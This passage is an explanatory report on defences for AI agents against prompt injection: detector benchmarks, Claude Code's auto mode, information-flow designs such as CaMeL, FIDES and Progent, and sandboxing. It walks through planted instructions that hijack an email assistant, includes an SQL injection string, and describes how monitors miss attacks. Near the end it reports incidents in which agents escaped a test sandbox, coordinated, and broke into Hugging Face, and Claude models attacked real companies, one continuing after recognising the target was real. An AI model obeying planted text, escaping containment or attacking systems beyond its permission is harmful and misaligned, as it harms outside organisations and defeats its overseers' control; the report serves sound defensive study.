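| Checker | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA | Harmless tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 2.1% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 59.8% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% | 69.1% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% |
| Judge (Llama-3.1-8B) | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% | Not reported |

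PromptGuard 2 rarely interrupted harmless work, as Meta intended, but it caught between 10% and 69% of attacks, depending on the benchmark. PIGuard did best on BIPIA but caught almost nothing on AgentDojo, where it also flagged a banking tool's message that a password had been updated. PIGuard's published training data includes 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. Liu concludes that a classifier works on text similar in form to its training examples, and that benchmark scores mostly measure this similarity. Horizon-Labs trained its classifier on agent-style text. That classifier led on both agent benchmarks, and Liu found no overlap between its training data and the tests.

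A builder should therefore test a classifier on the tool results of the agent it will protect, because a good score on other data is weak evidence of how well it will work there. Even then, the measured catch rate would be optimistic. Liu used only fixed attacks and expects an adaptive attacker to lower all the catch rates further.

### Independent tests of action checkers

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. It argues that people are worse at screening actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests. In a study the company commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each received one request to run a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% refused. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects,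 which may have made them less careful. Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but notes that it still missed 11% and wants more independent confirmation.

At Anthropic's request, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Part of the test used attacks Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement was not limited to known examples.

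Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is only weak evidence for the checker, because an average of just 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the models with no extra safeguards. The attacks had also been tuned against an older Claude model rather than auto mode, so the results don't show how well auto mode would resist an attacker who adapts to it. The attacks succeeded more often against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at 19.03% with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automatic reviewer, although the two modes may differ in more than the reviewer.

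A test that used harder cases found many more errors. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier version of auto mode on 128 requests in which the permitted targets were easy to confuse with forbidden ones, such as similarly named jobs belonging to different users. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the unsafe actions, partly because the classifier never receives file edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of all the actions that changed something. Among the actions it did receive, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

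A language model labelled the actions in that study, and a person who rechecked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their figures with Anthropic's 17%, because they chose to focus on ambiguous requests. Their results still suggest that the classifier is much better at spotting an obviously dangerous command than at working out what a vague request permits.

Some commands also give no sign of what they will do. A coding agent might run a standard command to delete old build files, and a script in the project might make that command delete the source code too. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested this with 102 dangerous tasks, each paired with a harmless task that had the same request and command. They also used 682 tasks from SABER, an existing benchmark that covers a wider range of harm. Their system, Caper, first runs the command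 in an isolated copy of the project and gives a judge a short report of what changed.

| Approval system | Harmful outcomes, hidden-danger tasks | Harmful outcomes, SABER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 19.7% |
| Auto mode | 62.7% | 14.8% |
| Caper | 7.8% | 6.7% |

The report also reduced false alarms, cutting the share of harmless twins that Caper's judge blocked from 61.8% to 1.0%. A stricter judge would not have solved the problem, because the dangerous and harmless versions looked the same until the command ran. The hidden-danger tasks test exactly the weakness that Caper addresses, so SABER probably gives a better idea of the general benefit. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode's classifier on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and Anthropic's own model might have done better or worse.

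### When hostile text reaches the checker

The central objection to this approach is that a checker built on a language model has the same basic weakness as the agent. A checker that reads Alice's email also reads the planted order, which may mislead both models. Xiang and colleagues report general agreement among security researchers that a language-model judge can be an unreliable guard for this reason. They still think some security decisions are too complex for rules and need a model. They propose giving that model a short, structured record instead of raw text from outside, and having it answer one narrow question, such as whether a proposed change to the agent's plan is malicious. An attacker would then have far fewer ways to influence the answer, and developers could train the model for that one task.

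Auto mode's classifier applies part of this idea. It receives no tool results, so it never reads the email or web page that hijacked the agent. Anthropic argues that it rarely needs to, because sending secret data to an unknown address conflicts with the user's request whatever prompted it. Anthropic also removes the agent's explanations, in case the agent produces a persuasive excuse. The classifier did worse on the overreach test when Anthropic included the tool results and explanations.

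Meta's AlignmentCheck takes the opposite approach and relies on reading the agent's reasoning. That reasoning may reveal a harmful aim before any action does, but hostile text may already have shaped it. Anthropic regards the two methods as complementary, since an agent might keep its aim out of its reasoning but still attempt an action that the classifier blocks.

Narrow input also leaves the checker with less evidence. If the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, auto mode's classifier can't determine whether the agent found the job's number in a search result or made it up. Caper's report restores some of the missing evidence, with at most 8 kilobytes of observed effects. However, Caper's judge also reads shortened tool results and, for small text files, the changed text, so an attacker's words can still reach it. Wu and colleagues tell the judge not to follow instructions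 in this text, but they have not tested Caper against an adaptive attacker.

A false account number in Alice's email is as hard for a checker to catch as for a trained model. The payment matches the user's request, and neither the tool call nor the email contains the correct number to compare it with. Wang and colleagues tested attacks that changed this kind of detail, and the attacks often succeeded against every defence they tried, including two that use extra model calls to check the agent's actions.

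## Enforcing fixed rules outside the model

Nothing in Alice's email reveals that an account number is false, so a trained model and a checker can both miss it. A fixed rule that accepts only account numbers from a trusted source can still stop the payment, because it rejects any number that arrived by email, whether right or wrong.

Supporters of this approach assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the model. They put ordinary software between the model and its tools to check each tool call against a written policy before it runs. The check is deterministic, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same answer, however persuasive the hostile text was. David C advises designers to put more effort into safeguards of this kind than into keeping malicious content away from the model. In the Microsoft study *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and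 colleagues (2025) argue that critical uses in business, banking and medicine need deterministic guarantees, which training and filters can't give.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Part of the case for fixed rules is historical. Many early websites built commands in SQL, the language programs use to send commands to databases, by pasting in a visitor's input, for example to look up the record where name = 'Smith'. A visitor who typed Smith' OR 'a'='a could make the database treat the quotation mark after Smith as the end of the name and the rest as part of the command, which would then match every record.

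Parameterised queries solved this. The program first sends the command with a blank where the name should go, and the database works out the command's structure. The program then supplies the name. Because the structure is already fixed, the database treats whatever the visitor typed as a name. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that "detection lost and structure won". The paper comes from the security company LaunchSafe and has not been peer reviewed.

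David C thinks comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it encourages people to expect a similar fix. A database can separate commands from values because SQL's grammar distinguishes them, but natural language has no such grammar. The same words, "Forward the statement to this address", are an instruction if the user writes them and text to summarize if Alice does.

Narisetty and colleagues accept this point and conclude that the separation has to happen outside the model. Tool calls are a natural place for it because, unlike the prompt, they have a fixed structure. But this provides only part of the protection that parameterised queries do. Software can check that the recipient field of an email contains a valid address, but it can't tell from the field alone whether the user or an attacker chose that address. The harness has to track where the address came from.

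### Reference monitors, integrity and least privilege

Security engineers developed the main ideas behind this approach in the 1970s, for computers that several people shared. In 1972 James Anderson described a reference monitor, a component that checks every access against a policy. It has to meet three requirements: no access can bypass it, the programs it controls can't alter it, and it is small enough for people to verify. In an agent, the monitor belongs just before the harness runs a tool call. People can verify a short program that compares calls with a list of rules, but not a language-model judge, because nobody can check how it would respond to every possible text.

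Kenneth Biba's integrity model, published in 1977, deals with contamination. It gives programs and data an integrity level and applies two rules:

- A program that reads data below its own level drops to the level of that data.
- A program may not write to anything above its current level.

This version of Biba's model is more flexible than a stricter one that forbids the reading altogether. An assistant starts at the user's level. When it reads Alice's email, it drops to the level of a message from outside, and from then on may not do anything that requires the user's authority, such as sending money. David C recommends a modern equivalent that came out of an online discussion between Willison and the developer Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, a model should have only the privileges of the party whose text it is processing.

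Least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975, limits a program to the access its task requires. An assistant that only has to draft a reply to Alice would therefore get no permission to send email. It also restrains an agent that overreaches. Biba's rules may not, because an agent that has read only trusted data stays at the user's integrity level even if it misunderstands what the user wants.

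### Labels for trust and secrecy

Information-flow control puts these ideas into practice by attaching labels to data. In the simplest scheme that Costa and colleagues describe, one label records whether data is trusted or untrusted, and another whether it is public or secret. Together they give four combinations:

```
             untrusted, secret
              /             \
   untrusted, public    trusted, secret
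              \             /
             trusted, public
```

Mathematicians call this arrangement a lattice. When a program mixes two pieces of data, the result takes the join of their labels, which is the lowest label at or above both. Combining a stranger's public web page with the user's private accounts therefore produces data labeled untrusted and secret. Data can move up the lattice freely, but moving it down needs an explicit exception.

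Real systems need more detailed labels than "secret", so a label can instead list the people who may read the data. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text that draws on both.

The difficulty comes when labelled data passes through a language model, because there is no precise way to tell which parts of the prompt influenced the answer. The safe assumption is that all of them did:

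label of output = label of message 1 ⊔ label of message 2 ⊔ … ⊔ label of message n

Here ⊔ stands for the join. A single untrusted email in the prompt therefore makes everything the model writes afterwards untrusted.

Costa and colleagues build their policies from two rules. The integrity rule allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the tool call and all its arguments are trusted. The confidentiality rule lets data leave through a channel only if every recipient is permitted to read it. On its own, the confidentiality rule would not prevent a hijacking, but it would limit what a hijacked agent could leak.

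### The bank-statement attack, step by step

A policy for the email assistant might look like this:

```
allow   read_email, search_files
allow   save_draft
allow   send_email(to, body)
        when the call is trusted
        and  "to" is trusted
        and  everyone in "to" may read "body"
refuse  everything else
```

The policy allows drafts whatever their labels, because a draft stays in the mailbox until the user sends it. Suppose that the model obeys the planted order completely:

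| Step | Labels | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a summary and a draft | Request: trusted | Nothing to check |
| The model calls read_email | Email: untrusted; the user and Alice may read it | Allows the call |
| The harness adds the email to the prompt | All further output: untrusted | Nothing to check |
| The model searches for the bank statement | Statement: trusted; only the user may read it | Allows the call |
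| The model calls send_email with the attacker's address and the statement | Address: untrusted, because it came from the email | Refuses the call |

The last call breaks all three conditions. It came from a model that had read an untrusted email, the address came from that email, and the person at that address is not allowed to read the statement. The monitor does not have to recognise an attack to detect these violations. The harness returns an error message, and the model can still save the draft.

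The same policy would also refuse a user's genuine request to send a document to an address in Alice's email, because the address would again be untrusted. Costa and colleagues measured the effect on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o and similar policies. In the banking tasks, strict labelling cut utility from 98.8% to 37.5% even with no attacker present, because the agent could do very little once it had read anything from outside. Several designs avoid this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

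### The Dual LLM pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model deals with the user and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them. To summarise an email, they work as follows:

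1. The controller gives the user's request to the privileged model, which asks for the latest email.
2. The controller fetches the email and stores it under the name $VAR1. The privileged model sees only the name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller inserts the real text and sends it to the quarantined model.
4. The controller stores the summary as $VAR2 and tells the privileged model that it is ready.
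5. The privileged model asks the controller to show $VAR2 to the user.

The planted order reaches only the quarantined model, which can't search for a bank statement or send one. Willison allows one exception to the separation, when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed list of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is on the list and pass it on.

Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and worse to use, and a single programming mistake that lets raw text through to the privileged model would remove the protection. The quarantined model's summary could also contain a message that persuades the user to copy private data into a website.

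A further gap remains if the task depends on details in the untrusted text. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send a file to an address in Alice's email. The quarantined model extracts the address, and the controller uses it without checking where it came from. The attacker can't make the assistant perform a different action but may be able to change the recipient.

### CaMeL

CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"), which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps the two models and labels values with capabilities, tags that record where a value came from and who may read it. Willison credits CaMeL with fixing a flaw in his own design. In an example he describes, the user asks the system to "Send Bob the document he requested in our last meeting". One model turns the request into a short program in a language similar to Python, and the system then checks the inputs and outputs of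 each step.

The program might fetch the meeting notes, extract the document's name and Bob's address, then fetch the document and send it. The model writes this program before it sees the notes, and according to Xiang and colleagues the plan then stays fixed. An instruction hidden in the notes therefore can't add a step to it.

Ordinary software called an interpreter runs the program line by line and tags each new value based on the values that went into it, so an address that a model extracted from the notes keeps the notes as its source. Before a tool call that could do harm, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. Xiang and colleagues give a simplified example of a policy, a short function that allows a proposed calendar event only if all the attendees are trusted. If hidden text in the meeting notes had changed Bob's address to the attacker's, a similar policy for email could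 stop the message or ask the user to confirm it.

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injections of the kind it is designed to stop succeeded. A loss of seven percentage points is small for such a strong guarantee, but AgentDojo's tasks favour a system with a fixed plan.

### FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built, lets the agent choose each step as it goes. It hides data from the main model only when that data would lower the trust level of the prompt. For instance, when the harness fetches Alice's email, the sender's address may stay visible if the mail server has authenticated it, while FIDES puts the body in a variable. The main model can then refer to the variable in later tool calls, as in the Dual LLM pattern. Because the main model's prompt stays trusted, the model can still take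 consequential actions.

This allows a more precise policy. For a tool that sends messages, FIDES can require a trusted recipient but accept a message body that contains untrusted text. The assistant can then send a summary of a web page to a colleague the user has named, but text on the page can't determine who receives it.

Some tasks depend on what the hidden text says. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who wants the agent to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them asks for a meeting. FIDES can handle this as follows:

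1. The main model asks a quarantined model whether there is a meeting request, and accepts only yes or no as an answer.
2. The main model reads the answer.
3. If it is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
4. The main model passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it.

An attacker can use the email to lie about a meeting, but the main model receives only one bit from it, which is too little to carry a new instruction. FIDES includes the type of answer in the label, so a policy can allow an action based on an untrusted yes or no and refuse one based on untrusted free text.

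In tests with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. FIDES let 21 through with its policy checks off and none with them on. AgentDojo's scoring marked three attacks on the full system as successful, but the team inspected them by hand and judged that they were not real successes.

The team got this zero after labelling as untrusted every data field that an AgentDojo attack used. The test therefore shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but not whether a builder who didn't know the attacks in advance would label the right fields. The tested version also left out the restriction to short answers such as yes or no, which most AgentDojo tasks don't need.

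The table shows the effect on utility when no attacker is present. The middle column is for an ordinary agent with labels and policy checks, and the last row is the simple average of the four settings.

| Setting | No checks | Labels and checks | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
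| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

FIDES recovered only part of the loss, and in the travel tasks it did worse than the simpler agent. Many travel tools could run safely on untrusted data, so hiding that data gained little, and GPT-4o often misused the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES's average lead over the labelled agent grew from 8 to 16 points.

A better model would not remove all of the loss, because some banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is meant to prevent. About 43% of the banking and Slack tasks depend in some way on what the agent finds during the task, compared with 5% of the workspace tasks.

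### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) takes a simpler approach, checking each tool call without tracking where its data came from. A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under stated conditions on its arguments, such as a particular recipient, a maximum number or a text pattern. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. By default, it then sends the agent an error message, but it can instead end the run or ask the user what to do.

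In their main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the jobs in an email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. One of those messages contains an order to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. By that stage the policy allows the agent to read 20 recent emails and to send Slack messages to the user:

```
allow  read_emails     when recent = 20
allow  send_slack_msg  when to = the user's own account
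```

When the agent tries to forward the inbox, Progent blocks the call because no rule allows the agent to send email. The agent receives an explanation and then posts the summary.

Nobody could write a policy by hand for every request, so a language model drafts one from the user's request and the list of tools. The model can propose changes during the task, but any change that would allow something new needs approval. A fixed procedure decides whether to allow each tool call, but the quality of the policy depends on the model that wrote it.

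In tests with GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% with little effect on utility. Shi and colleagues imitated a careless user by having every proposed policy change approved automatically. When they kept the first version of each policy unchanged, the rate was 2.5%, so most of the protection came from rules that the model wrote before the agent had read anything hostile.

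On ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks used tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of genuine tools, and the team could stop them all with handwritten rules. Progent also reduced the rate for Claude Sonnet 4, a more resistant model, from 6.8% to 0.5% on AgentDojo. These figures come from fixed attacks and don't measure resistance to adaptive attackers.

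Progent is also the easiest of the four designs to add to an existing agent. Narisetty and colleagues point out that CaMeL requires developers to rewrite the agent and FIDES requires them to adopt a new planner, while Progent can run as a proxy, a separate program that the agent's traffic passes through. However, a proxy can't check built-in tools that bypass it, so it fails Anderson's first requirement for those tools. Developers can have Progent check them too by adding a few lines of its code to the agent.

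Progent ignores the source of data, so it can miss leaks that labels would catch. Suppose the user asks the assistant to reply to Alice, whose email contains a hidden request for the bank statement. A rule that allows email to Alice would let the statement through unless the rule also restricted the content. FIDES would block the email because Alice isn't allowed to read the statement.

### The Agents Rule of Two

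These designs need detailed policies. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a guideline that a builder can apply before writing any. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta recommends that an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input;
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
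- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should not work without supervision. Meta suggests human approval or another reliable form of checking.

The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta, but the rule's third property also includes changes such as deleting files or making a booking. A builder can make a mailbox assistant comply in any of three ways. The assistant could process only messages from trusted senders, which removes A. It could run in a test environment with no real data, which removes B. Or it could send email only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has approved the text, which removes C.

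Meta allows an agent to switch between combinations within a session if the switch breaks the path of an attack. For example, an agent could browse the web and then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens any internal systems. Ordinary software can enforce such a switch.

The rule is easy to apply, but it applies to whole sessions. An assistant that reads the user's mail and replies to strangers has all three properties, and without supervision it would have to give up one of them. Labels could still let it do some of this work safely. Meta also warns that the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that human approval can fail if the user approves a request without reading it.

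### Use in products

Some companies have begun to apply these ideas. In *The Archestra Dual LLM Pattern*, Iskhakov (2025), chief technology officer of Archestra, describes the company's version of Willison's design. His example is a coding assistant that reads a bug report containing a hidden instruction to publish secret keys. Claude Code's auto mode also uses fixed rules, but only to decide which actions its classifier has to review.

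Other evidence is less direct. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises customers that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system but doesn't establish which actions it is authorised to take. It doesn't describe what OpenAI's own products enforce. Shi and colleagues connected Progent to LangChain and the OpenAI Agents SDK, which developers use to build agents, and to the coding agent OpenHands. Attacks succeeded around 1% of the time in those tests, but the researchers ran the tests themselves, and the results don't show that the makers of these tools have adopted Progent.

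### What rules and labels miss

Labels follow data that a program copies, but an agent can also reveal a secret through its choices. Suppose a user tells an assistant to email Bob only if the bank balance is above £10,000. Even if the message doesn't mention the balance, Bob learns something about it when the message arrives. Costa and colleagues promise only that secret data will not flow out directly, a property called explicit secrecy. They consider a guarantee that also covered choices too restrictive, because after using a tool that can read secrets, an agent could use almost no tools whose effects outsiders can see.

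These indirect leaks are called side channels. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers demonstrated two against their own system. One worked by triggering an error, so the attacker could learn something from whether the program failed.

Wrong labels are probably a more ordinary risk. Willison's design trusts everything the user types, but a user might paste in text from a hostile website. Costa and colleagues inferred who could read an email from its sender and recipients, but someone might have shared it more widely. They also suggest that a system could mark a document as trusted after an injection detector clears it. That would recover some utility, but the guarantee would depend on a detector that attackers may be able to fool. Narisetty and colleagues add that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted, so a developer who forgets a label creates a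 gap.

Rules that check one call at a time can also miss harm that builds up over many calls. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Perplexity and two universities, gives the example of a planted log entry that causes an agent to restart a service repeatedly. The agent has permission for each restart, but together the restarts keep the service offline. RATION adds running totals to the rules, such as a maximum number of emails per task. It also compares the number of tool calls with past runs of similar tasks. If the agent exceeds the usual range, the system asks it to reconsider and then raises the threshold by half, so this check interrupts an attack but may not end it.

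On three benchmarks, including AgentDojo and ASB, RATION reduced the attack success rate to 1.4% or less. On the newer DTap, where an automated attacker wrote the attacks instead of filling in templates, the rate fell only from 38.7% to 16.5%. Low rates on the older benchmarks may therefore be weak evidence of how well a defence will work against more varied attacks.

Finally, a monitor that checks actions does not stop harmful text. CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude this problem, as do Shi and colleagues. In the Dual LLM pattern and in FIDES, the quarantined model still reads Alice's email, and a planted sentence could make it return an empty or misleading summary. An attacker could also persuade a shopping agent to prefer a particular product, and if the user asked the agent to choose, the policy would allow the purchase.

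## Running agents in a sandbox

A policy on tool calls works best when the call describes the whole action, as a call to send an email does. Coding agents do much of their work through a command line, where one short command to run a project's tests may start dozens of other programs. Checking only the command doesn't reveal what all of those programs will do.

A sandbox limits what the programs an agent runs can reach. The operating system or the hardware enforces the limits, so they hold whatever the agent has read or decided. Anthropic makes this argument in its Claude Code documentation, adding that the boundary still holds when an approved command does more than its name suggests. The limit on the damage is the same whether the agent was hijacked or overreached, so nobody has to work out which happened.

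A sandbox also means the agent has to ask for approval less often. Claude Code can run most commands inside the sandbox without approval, which is useful if users approve nearly every request anyway.

In their survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that a system's structure should enforce its boundaries, because instructions in a prompt are too weak. They identify five boundaries, including those between an agent and its tools and between one agent and another. A sandbox mainly protects the point where an agent's decisions become actions and can leave the other boundaries open.

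### Levels of isolation

Sandboxes differ in how much they share with the host, the computer they run on. The most important shared component is usually the kernel, the part of the operating system that controls every program's access to files, memory and the network.

| Level | What separates the agent's programs | What they share with the host |
|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions | Rules on which files and connections a program may use | The kernel, and any files the rules leave open |
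| Container | A separate view of files, processes and the network | The kernel |
| User-space kernel | An extra program that handles most requests to the kernel | The kernel, through a much narrower opening |
| Virtual machine or microVM | A kernel of their own, on simulated hardware | The physical machine and the software that divides it |
| Separate machine | Their own hardware | Only the network and any shared accounts |

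Process restrictions are the lightest option, and a container goes further by giving programs their own file system. In both cases, a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape, because the agent's code uses the same kernel as everything else on the host. A user-space kernel, such as Google's gVisor, reduces this risk by handling most requests itself, so the agent's code has fewer ways to reach the host's kernel.

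A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an agent that takes control of that kernel still has to get past the software that divides up the physical machine. A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine that starts quickly. Anthropic rates a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest isolation among the options for running Claude Code. Stronger isolation usually costs more to run.

Stronger isolation only makes it harder for an agent to break out of the sandbox, and the agent may not need to break out to do harm. If a virtual machine contains a database password and can reach the database, the agent can log in. Anthropic warns that any sandbox with outbound network access can leak whatever the agent can read, and that an agent with write access to a project can still damage it. A hidden script that deletes a project's source code would therefore succeed in most coding sandboxes, although the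 rest of the computer would be safe.

### File limits and network allowlists

File limits set which files a program may read and which it may change. A network allowlist names the addresses the program may contact and blocks all others. A builder can switch on either control without the other.

Suppose a coding agent follows instructions in a bug report and runs a script that copies the developer's login keys to an attacker's server. A file limit can stop the script from reading the keys, and a network allowlist can stop it from sending them. With file limits alone, the script can still send out any secret the builder forgot to protect.

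An allowlist alone also fails, because the script could change a file that another program will run later, such as one that the computer loads whenever the user opens a command line. That program runs outside the sandbox with full network access, so it can send the keys. Anthropic concludes that effective sandboxing needs both controls, and advises builders to check that an exception to one doesn't undo the other.

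An allowlist also has to be narrow, because it controls where data goes but doesn't check what the data contains. A coding agent may need github.com to download code, but attackers can have accounts there too, so the same entry also lets the agent send them stolen data.

### Claude Code's sandbox

Claude Code's built-in sandbox uses process restrictions. On a Mac it relies on Seatbelt, which is part of the operating system, and on Linux it uses an open-source tool called bubblewrap. Both apply to the shell commands that the agent runs and to every program those commands start. According to Anthropic, the default settings work as follows:

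- **Writing:** commands can change files in the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds. Even there, they can't change certain files that Claude Code loads settings or code from, since a command could use those files to give itself more access.
- **Reading:** commands can read almost the whole computer, including files that contain passwords and keys, unless the user blocks them.
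- **Network:** commands have no direct connection. They go through a proxy outside the sandbox, which compares each requested address with an allowlist that starts out empty. For a new address, Claude Code asks the user or, in auto mode, the classifier.

The reading rule allows broad access, so protecting secrets depends heavily on the network rule. Users can reduce the risk by hiding credentials. A command then receives a placeholder instead of the real access token, and the proxy inserts the token only into requests to approved addresses, so the command can use the token without holding a copy it could leak.

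Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on. If it can't start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside. Depending on the settings, the retry needs approval from the user or the auto-mode classifier, or runs with no check. Organisations can disable both fallbacks. Unless they do, the boundary partly depends on the same human and model judgements it was meant to make less important.

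Anthropic says the sandbox "is not a complete isolation boundary". The proxy relies on the address a program gives it and doesn't normally inspect encrypted traffic, so a program might reach a forbidden server by misstating its destination.

### What a sandbox does for the email assistant

Suppose a developer builds Alice's assistant on Claude Code and connects it to a mailbox. If the planted order makes the assistant upload the bank statement to the attacker's server with a shell command, the proxy can block the connection. But if the assistant sends the statement with its mail tool, the built-in sandbox won't stop it, because the sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude Code's file and web tools run outside it, as do the local programs that connect the agent to services such as mail.

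Even if the developer put all of Claude Code, including the mail tool, inside a virtual machine, the assistant would still need the mail tool to reach the mail server, so the server would have to be on the allowlist. The stolen bank statement and a genuine reply to Alice would then travel over the same permitted connection. File limits wouldn't help either if the statement is an attachment in the mailbox, because the tool fetches it from the server.

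To stop the theft, the developer has to restrict the tool itself, for instance by limiting the allowed recipients, or let the assistant only save drafts. A sandbox is most useful for agents that run code, because their possible actions are too varied to list. For an assistant with a few well-defined tools, rules on those tools give better protection.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026

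In July 2026, agents at OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to test the models' full ability, so it relied more on the sandbox to contain them.

Each agent ran in an isolated environment with no direct internet access and installed software through an internal package service that many agents shared. According to OpenAI's technical report, this service became the main way out of the isolated environments. From 8 July, agents used previously unknown flaws in it to reach the public internet, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

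No outsider had told the agents to do this, so it was a case of overreach. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may be impossible. They made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another while looking for ways around the test.

The agents should not have been able to hold such discussions. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated through the package service, which its makers had not designed to keep users apart. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack. Separate sandboxes did not isolate the agents from each other because every sandbox had access to that service.

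METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 very long records. They didn't examine the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems or check OpenAI's report, so most of the evidence about which technical controls failed comes from OpenAI.

OpenAI reports failures of the sandbox itself. On 9 July, two agents independently took full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. One then tried to reach the internet. A separate network control blocked it, but it found another route through the package service. On 19 July, agents escaped from one of that service's containers through a publicly known flaw in the kernel, the weak point all containers share.

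An internal OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access in late May. In early July, after agents had taken over the package service, OpenAI closed the routes they had used and stopped giving new runs a shared password. It restarted the cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the next day agents used the same service to reach the internet again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warning signs, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

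Afterwards, OpenAI removed the package service from this environment. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines, with independent network controls at both the sandbox and the surrounding infrastructure.

### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

The OpenAI incident led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models were doing exercises where the task was to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text.

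According to the prompt, the models had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment. The models didn't have to break out of anything. When they came across real computers, they mostly treated them as part of the exercise.

The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

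- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs and continued after recognising that the system was real. It reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. It had considered that the internet might be real but talked itself out of the idea.
- An internal research model broke into one company's application, then concluded that the target was real and stopped.

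Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The three incidents involved six of those runs, or about one in 23,500. That is very low, but at the same rate a million runs would include about 43 with break-ins. The rate doesn't measure how likely a sandbox is to fail, because Anthropic did not publish how many runs actually had an open connection, and most models in most runs may have had no reason to look for one.

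The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports a later and much larger search, which brought the total to four incidents. All four happened in test environments built by the same partner, which suggests that one faulty set-up caused the problem. A rate of four in 481 million would therefore be a poor measure of how well other set-ups work.

The OpenAI case shows another problem with counting runs. METR says OpenAI's tests launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of them. But the agents were not independent trials, because one that found an opening could tell the others, and a rare discovery became common within days.

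### OpenAI's incident of 20 September

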